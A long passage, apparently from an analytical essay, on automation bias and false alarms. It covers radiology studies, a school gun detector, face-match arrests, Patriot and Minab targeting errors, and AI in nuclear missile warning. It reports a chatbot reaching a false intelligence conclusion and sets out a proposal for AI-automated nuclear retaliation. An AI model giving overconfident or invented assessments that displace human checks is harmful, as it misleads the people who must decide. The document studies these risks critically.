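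Fusion can also remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. Officers recognised those alarms as false by comparing NORAD's processed display with data from the sensors. If the fusion software had been their only source, a fault in it would have looked like agreement among all the sensors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* presents a hypothetical version of the 1980 episode in which an AI-generated assessment replaces the missile count. A call to NORAD might not have helped if the staff there didn't know how the software had reached its conclusion.

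A safer design sends each sensor's data to the operators by a route that bypasses the fusion software, and shows which sensors support the combined assessment and which do not. The backup system also needs to be separate from the main one. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a standby computer with hardware and software that the Defense Department said were completely different from those that had failed.

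## What people do when the machine raises an alarm

Operators of detection systems usually promise that a person will check an alarm before anyone acts on it. This check helps most if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. But a reviewer normally knows the machine's answer before looking at the evidence, and may give that answer too much weight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

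A human check can be almost worthless if the reviewer accepts most of the false alarms. The bag scanner described at the start raised 189 alarms per 10,000 bags, 99 of them false, so 48% were real. Suppose a reviewer upholds every real alarm and rejects 80% of the false ones. About 20 false alarms remain, and 82% of the alarms that reach the guards are real. If the reviewer rejects only 20% of the false ones, about 79 remain, and the share of real alarms is just 53%.

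### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Radiologists ought to be hard to mislead, since judging images is their profession. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but really chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

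| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because the middle column shows results for readers helped by a correct suggestion, not readers working alone. Still, even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A product on sale would presumably make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, which would do less damage overall but also give readers fewer chances to learn to distrust it.

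A wrong rating can be too low or too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) examined false alarms separately. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (arterial bulges that can burst), once without AI and once with the AI's marks. Some marks were on harmless structures, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off.

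On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest possible rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with the marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the experts. But the results may really differ from those of the mammogram experiment, because an expert can examine the spot a mark points to, while a suggested rating comes with no explanation that anyone could check.

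People can also become more certain without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing AI output. They changed ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that records an AI finding and a person's confident agreement with it may therefore have less evidence than it appears to have.

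Telling people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even though they had heard that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would miss this problem.

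### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Military operators often have much less time than radiologists. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task that air-defence crews perform. The experiment worked like this:

1. Participants practised on five pictures of aircraft, deciding whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They learned after each one whether they were right.
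2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and the identifying features partly or entirely hidden.
3. After most answers they received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Whether the advice was correct was random.
4. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

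People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were two possible answers, so about half of the advice should have contradicted the first answer. If people changed their answer only in those rounds, they followed the contradicting advice nearly half the time.

That is a lot of influence for advice no better than a coin toss, but the participants didn't know how accurate it was and had good reason to doubt themselves. They had averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. A trained operator should have more confidence in their own judgement. Changing an answer was not always a mistake either, since some of the advice was correct.

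Task conditions had fairly small effects. Harder rounds, which combined time pressure and hidden features, raised the rate of switching by about 3.4 percentage points. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points, and each extra correct practice answer lowered it by 1.1 points. People followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in training.

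Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with some background in AI would change their answer 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain, since few participants knew much about AI and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

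Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the academy's sample less prone to it. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the academy selects its students, so training may not be the whole explanation. The paper also warns that individual operators are not the only source of risk, because senior officers decide how an organisation uses its AI.

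Workload probably matters more in a real control room than in a ten-round experiment. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established that people rely more on automation when their attention is strained. An alarm's wording may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative models could increase automation bias because their fluent language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this. For example, a guard who would have questioned a bare "handgun, 98%" might believe a hallucinated report that describes which hand holds the pistol.

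### Systems that cry wolf

The opposite failure is alarm fatigue. After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop responding. Nurses and doctors know the problem from bedside monitors that sound all day for harmless reasons. Even a single failure can damage trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally very reliable system after it failed.

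False alarms add up quickly across a large camera network. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. The state's Office of the Inspector General for Education counted 9,500 cameras and thousands of alerts since 2023, according to The Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun*. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer suing the school system puts the number of false positives at 12 a day. At that rate, each camera would produce one about every two years on average. A school testing one camera for a month would probably see none, but the central safety office receives the false alarms from every camera.

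The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives. Some of those alerts could have correctly detected a gun, such as a police officer's, but this makes little difference to the reviewers. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right about whether to call the police more than 99% of the time, but would miss every armed intruder.

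Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it could make alarm fatigue worse. Test cases with known answers can help with both. Airports already add fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Managers could likewise insert convincing false alarms to measure how many a reviewer accepts. The software would have to reveal the test before anyone else received the alarm, to avoid a repeat of NORAD's false alarm of 1979.

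### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

At about 7 p.m. on 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, waiting for a ride home from football practice. Allen had been eating a bag of crisps, and Omnilert flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The alert had a confidence of 90%, according to the students' legal complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

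Omnilert's monitoring team, the first human check, looked at the image, mistook the object for a gun and forwarded the alert to the school system. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun. Allen, who also saw the image, told reporters that "it looked like a bag of chips" (The Banner, *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*).

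The second check worked, but police came anyway. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published the times below, except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
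| 7:21 | A dispatcher sends officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no gun.

The inspector general's report explains how the principal could have missed the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image of Allen's hand. Someone who does this on a phone can overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

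The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while school officials said she didn't know the alert had been cancelled. The inspector general's account supports the officials, though it relies on what the principal told investigators. According to the complaint, she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert. The screenshot would have shown the image that caused the mistake but not any later cancellation.

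The school system said it had trained administrators in person before switching on the detection system, but it provided no attendance records, so the investigators could not verify this.

Contrary to the popular account, the report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip, and not to the crisp packet itself. It also found no sign of racial bias, a finding Allen's family disputes. The Banner explains the finding by saying that the software analyzes a moving object and not the person's race. But a classifier can make more errors with one group even if race is not among its inputs, so comparing the rates of false alerts for different groups would be better evidence.

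The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in *Omnilert*, the students allege unlawful searches and negligence, and want a court to bar the schools from using the system until there are adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. The schools and the police declined to comment.

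Just after the incident, Omnilert said that the system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. In its later reply to the lawsuit, it apologised and said that the incident should not have happened. But it defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, arguing that missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

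Its argument for a low threshold is reasonable if people first respond to an alarm by looking at a picture, but not if the alarm can reach armed officers without anyone confirming that it is still active, as it did at Kenwood.

### Arrests after face matches

Most alerts from the live facial recognition systems described earlier were correct because enough wanted people walked past the cameras. A detective who searches a huge collection of photographs for one unknown suspect has less reason to trust the result.

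In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of her fake identity cards through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee and then faced charges in North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after her lawyer produced bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

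She is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million. However, part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations in an unrelated case, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

The match should have been easy to question. According to the lawsuit, Lipps has a tattoo on her neck and the woman in the bank's footage did not. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that local police policies also forbid officers to rely on a face match alone. And the search had used the photograph on the fake card, so even a correct match would have identified only the person in that photograph, who may not have been the woman at the bank.

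Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance pictures through the system, so they believed a second check had been done. The department admitted errors, stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of such leads. The city has declined to comment on the lawsuit.

The score displayed beside a match usually measures how similar two images are on the software's own scale. People can misread an "85% match" as an 85% chance that the police have found the right person, but several strangers in a large database may score that high.

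Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face matches, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June, reports over a dozen. The real number is probably higher. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, and a suspect who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it. Without a count of all searches, the known cases also can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

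Garvie attributes many of these errors to officers who did not take further steps to verify the match. Defenders of the technology usually make the same point, and companies like Clearview describe a match as a lead to investigate, not an identification. Police should use it that way. But if the technology is safe only when detectives follow those instructions, it will sometimes put innocent people in jail, because busy detectives won't always follow them.

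### The Patriot shoot-downs

Some false alarms lead to deaths, whereas a person mistakenly arrested can still be released, even after months. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

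Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Problems with the system for telling friend from foe contributed. This system sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly one automatically replies. A crew that gets no reply may have found an enemy, or a friend whose equipment has failed. The missing reply was therefore weak evidence for the Patriot's classification, although it looked like independent support.

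The crews were also following their organisation's established practice, which favoured the system's automatic settings. An operator who doubted the machine would have had to depart from normal procedure within seconds, and training individual operators to be sceptical would do little to change that.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in many news reports, which have blamed AI for the strike.

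Some facts don't depend on anonymous sources. Commercial satellite pictures show that the school was walled off from a neighbouring military compound by 2017 and had a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Trump administration first suggested that Iran was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

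The explanation for the error comes mostly from unnamed officials who described a Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said that the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility, and that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that staff used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources, to cut some target checks from hours to minutes. Nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site.

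The same officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to notice old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said nothing showed its software had caused the error. The Pentagon has not published the full investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

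No one has shown that a classifier mislabelled a picture of the school as a military base. The wrong label was apparently already in the database, entered when it was correct or nearly so. Minab is therefore weak evidence about confident misclassification by AI, but if the officials are right, it is a serious case of automation bias. Staff treated the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the target was sound, which would have been reasonable only if Maven could detect outdated entries. Fargo's detectives had made a similar assumption about photographs that nobody had checked.

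After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done the check the staff expected, but it doesn't suggest that Palantir had promised that check or settle who was responsible. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the strike. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission.

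### Helping reviewers reject a false alarm

Reviewers need to see the evidence behind an alarm, as NORAD's officers did in 1979 and 1980. The safety officials at Kenwood recognised the crisps from the picture. But access to the evidence doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could see every mammogram and still followed the wrong suggestions.

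A stricter procedure would make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. The machine can still influence them, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered first and still often changed their minds. But the system would have a record of the disagreement and could pass the case to someone else, instead of letting the reviewer switch to the machine's answer unnoticed. This procedure takes longer because the reviewer has to examine the whole image without a mark showing where to look.

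A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers have the same bias. Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If two such readers made their errors independently, both would be wrong in about 64% of those cases, compared with about 30% for two very experienced readers. If the second reader knew the first one's answer, both would probably be wrong more often.

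The European Union's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to 2 December 2027. It doesn't cover gun detectors like Omnilert, because they don't identify people.

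No trial has shown how many false matches the rule would stop, but the Lipps case suggests it could matter. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police went ahead on their own. If officers from both departments had needed to agree, their disagreement would have stopped the arrest.

Cancelling an alarm also has to work in practice. After the Kenwood incident, Maryland's inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system,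 and would allow them to be overridden only if designated reviewers agreed. This would leave a way to correct a mistaken cancellation if the gun turned out to be real.

The committee also recommends that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers. Nobody appears to have tested this in a trial, but it takes little effort, and it would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood. When the dispatcher sent the police at 7:21, the safety office had known for about 15 minutes that there was no gun.

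## What AI would change in nuclear missile warning

In 1960 the Thule computer detected objects and forecast their paths, and officers decided whether its warnings were real. American missile warning still divides the work roughly this way. AI could improve the detection and forecasting, or it could take over some of the officers' judgment, which is much riskier.

### How the United States detects a launch

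The United States watches for missiles with infrared satellites and ground radars, one of them still at Thule, now Pituffik Space Base. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the system as semi-automated. Software helps to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. In outline, a warning develops like this:

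1. A satellite registers a hot spot, and software checks whether it moves like a rising missile. If so, the software starts a track, a series of readings that it attributes to one object.
2. The software estimates what kind of missile it is and where it is heading.
3. Operators examine the data, check the equipment and look for an innocent explanation.
4. Several minutes after the satellites, the radars either detect the missile or find nothing. Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, depends on this step.
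5. NORAD judges whether North America is under attack, and senior officers consult the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

The president has only part of an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight to decide how to respond. As a rough illustration, suppose satellites report the launch two minutes into the flight and a radar confirms the track at minute 12. Officers need three more minutes to assess the warning and reach the president, and a launch order has to go out by minute 24 for the threatened missiles to launch before they are hit. That leaves the president nine minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave almost no time.

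### What is in use and what is planned

Participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that parts of the nuclear command system already include AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* mentions "simpler forms of AI" in early-warning sensors. That phrase could cover anything from a small trained classifier to older pattern-matching software.

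In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI was "integral" to its mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the statement as a sign of rapid change. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, however, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true, because a command can use AI for most of its data analysis without changing how it judges a missile warning.

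Two other projects have gone beyond the proposal stage. According to Agahi, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

The second is Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* describes a network of interceptors in low orbit, with a first capability due in 2028. The command has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and says AI must be part of the defences because modern missiles are so fast and manoeuvrable. Some interceptors are meant to hit missiles while their motors are still burning, a phase that lasts only a few minutes. That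 leaves less time for a human check than the president would have. A false alarm here would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still lead an interceptor to destroy another country's space rocket.

A Pentagon plan for combining warning data was still at the proposal stage in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to build a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the system should combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence, and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Its alerts should include confidence scores and could go to a human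 analyst or straight into automated processes.

According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026), the Pentagon wants AI tools that give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when the data is degraded. This is worrying because a well-calibrated system should usually become less confident when its data gets worse. The plan covers space and missile threats in general, though, so it may never feed into nuclear decisions.

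Other uses are only suggestions so far. Agahi mentions using AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to monitor sensor readings for patterns that indicate a fault.

### The case for more AI

Fewer false tracks would help. In the imagined warning system, a filter that removed nine in ten false alarms would lengthen the average gap between them from two years to 19. Nearly all alarms would still be false, but officers would be dangerously distracted much less often.

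Using AI to sort tracks by speed, shape and altitude might have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983, because sunlight on a cloud doesn't climb like a rocket. It would not have helped in 1995, when the object was a rocket, or in 1979, when NORAD's simulated missiles presumably behaved like real ones. It would not have helped in 1980 either, because that alarm came from a wrong number in a message and there was no track to sort.

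Agahi argues that fault detection would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But the faults that caused the 1979 and 1980 alarms were downstream of the sensors, so monitoring would have to cover the whole path from sensor to screen. A program without AI could have rejected both alarms within seconds by comparing the missile count on each screen with the sensor data.

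The argument that AI could give leaders more time is popular with people who otherwise worry about the technology. Messmer (2025), in the think tank Chatham House's article *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that faster analysis could leave more time for decisions and de-escalation. In *From Earth to Orbit* (2026), an account of its own products, the contractor Lockheed Martin likewise presents AI as support for overloaded operators.

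AI may save only a little time. If it cut the assessment in the example from three minutes to one, the president would have 11 minutes instead of nine. Most of the delay is the ten minutes spent waiting for the missile to rise into the radar's view, which software can't shorten. The only way to avoid that delay is to stop waiting for the radar, which would leave the warning without a second sensor.

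Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a more radical case in 2019, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles, nuclear-armed underwater drones and other new weapons leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy would have less reason to try such an attack if a machine were certain to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

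The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it searched for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. An automated system that acted on satellite and radar warnings instead of waiting for an explosion would be much more exposed to false alarms. The deterrence argument supports a guaranteed response, but that response need not come before the first explosion.

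Scharre and Depp took a more limited position in 2024, arguing that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. Schwartz and Horowitz cite them for the claim that AI could make warning more accurate, and also for the danger that operators would trust the AI too much.

### The case against

A model has no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Messmer adds that each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, so a model trained on other crises could misread the signals. A neural network's answers are also hard to explain, so an officer with three minutes to assess a warning has little chance of finding out why the model gave it.

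A model may also lack context. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a threat requires political and military knowledge. In 1995 the crucial context was a notice Norway had sent in advance. Current language models could easily read such a notice, so part of the problem is getting the right documents to the system in time.

Giving a warning system political information can introduce bias. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it selective data, which tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was primitive by today's standards, but a better model would have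 the same problem if its users selected its data in the same way.

The most important objection is that a "human in the loop" who is formally in charge may be necessary but insufficient, because AI can make the information that person relies on less reliable. This concern prompted a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, which interviewed 32 experts. The organization went further in September 2026 in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, asking what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they can't keep up without it.

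An incident from the war with Iran suggests how this could happen. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because they believed it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and reached a false conclusion. The analyst, again with AI's help, put that conclusion into a standard report, which looked to commanders like any other.

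Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. Several people had accepted the claim before this human check caught the error. The sources said similar errors had happened before. A missile warning would leave no time for such an extensive review, and the Defense Innovation Unit's plan would mix intelligence reports like this one with sensor data.

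Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even accurate information can mislead. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6% among people told that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told that it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

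Everyone in the experiment had clear casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that better data alone won't make leaders give deaths their proper weight. The participants were ordinary citizens deciding whether to strike first, a very different situation from that of a president responding to a warning. The result is more relevant if the software that assesses an attack also prepares the list of responses, because which options it includes could influence the decision even if it describes each one accurately.

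Governments may also have a reason to remove human checks. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear use if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants were told that President Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected the intervention. Those told about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those told that Putin would decide.

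Two further experiments, one with 117 members of parliament, also gave some support for the effect, though the results were not fully consistent. The public thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems. They worry that a leader who wants to be believed might adopt one, and that a false alarm could then start a nuclear war without anyone having a chance to reject it.

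### Where the two sides agree

Almost everyone in the debate wants a person to decide on any nuclear launch, and most see some use for AI in detecting missiles. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a ban on AI throughout the nuclear command system would be "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to improve early warning greatly, but insists that the launch decision must stay with the president. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many scholars who fear AI's destabilising effects also see benefits in using it for early warning.

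They disagree about the assessment that comes between detection and launch. Erin Dumbacher argues in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that people must stay in control of early warning as well as launch until engineers can prevent faults such as hallucination. This may not conflict with McGuire's support for AI in warning, depending largely on whether officers see the sensor data or only a conclusion drawn from it.

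### One signal under two designs

Suppose a satellite detects a hot spot near an enemy's missile field during a crisis. Cloud partly covers the area, and the spot disappears after 90 seconds. It might be a missile, a fire at a fuel depot or reflected sunlight. AI filters the readings for people to assess in the first design below, and issues the assessment itself in the second.

| Time | AI filters the readings | AI issues the assessment |
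|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | The software compares the spot with known launches and gives it a middling score | The software combines the spot with reports of troop movements and unusual radio traffic |
| Minute 2 | Operators see the score and the satellite data | Operators see "missile launch, 94%" and a written explanation |
| Minutes 3–11 | Operators check the satellite, look for a fire and wait for the radar | Officers start to discuss responses |
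| Minute 12 | Operators see the radar data separately | The software adds the radar data and changes the percentage |
| Minute 15 | The president hears what each sensor detected | The president hears the new percentage |

The filter can delete the reading from a real missile, perhaps because the missile is a new type, and then no one knows there was anything to check. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the filter rank readings instead of deleting them, and by sending radar data to the operators by another route so that they have a second chance to notice the missile.

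The filter can also let a false track through, and the operators would have to catch it with less practice than they have now. With a false alarm every two years, an officer who serves for three years has a 79% chance of seeing at least one. If the filter lengthens the interval between false alarms to 19 years, the chance falls to 15%. The alarms that remain would also be the more convincing ones, so exercises would have to replace the lost experience.

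An AI assessment can fail in the same ways and in several others. At minute 2, radar can't yet detect a missile, so the 94% figure is based on one physical sensor and on reports about the crisis, which would be alarming whether or not anyone had launched a missile. Officers could easily mistake the high figure for agreement between independent sources.

The AI's written explanation could include invented details, or several reports could repeat one mistake. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a missile strike exists only in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The label marking the strike as an exercise gets lost, and an officer receives three consistent documents about a strike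 that never happened.

An inflated probability can also remain too high after contrary evidence arrives. Suppose the radar would detect 99% of real missiles and finds nothing at minute 12. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of an attack from 94% to about 14%. A president might still find a one-in-seven chance of a nuclear attack frightening, although that figure is only as reliable as the original 94%. Operators using the first design would see one brief hot spot and a radar that found nothing, and would probably dismiss the alarm.

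Besides combining faint signals, the second design wouldn't get tired, and it could well be right more often than the officers on ordinary readings. But nobody could show that it was better in a nuclear crisis, because there are no past attacks on which to compare the two.

### China's two-sensor problem

China has both kinds of sensor but may not require them to agree. The Pentagon assesses that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch before an enemy's first missiles exploded. Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that this posture probably lacks dual phenomenology. Their analysis relies mainly on published Chinese military and technical writing.

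A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, unlike American military analysts. More recently, the director of a missile research office was praised for removing security measures that slowed command. Chinese studies of false alarms mostly propose technical fixes, with little discussion of political rules that might delay a response.

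Researchers with military ties, including some at a missile test site, have worked on data fusion software that combines measurements from several sensors to determine whether an object is a ballistic missile. As with any fusion software, operators may be unable to tell from the combined result whether two kinds of sensor really agree. Richter and Tom worry that operators would rely on a confident result anyway if missiles appeared to be on the way.

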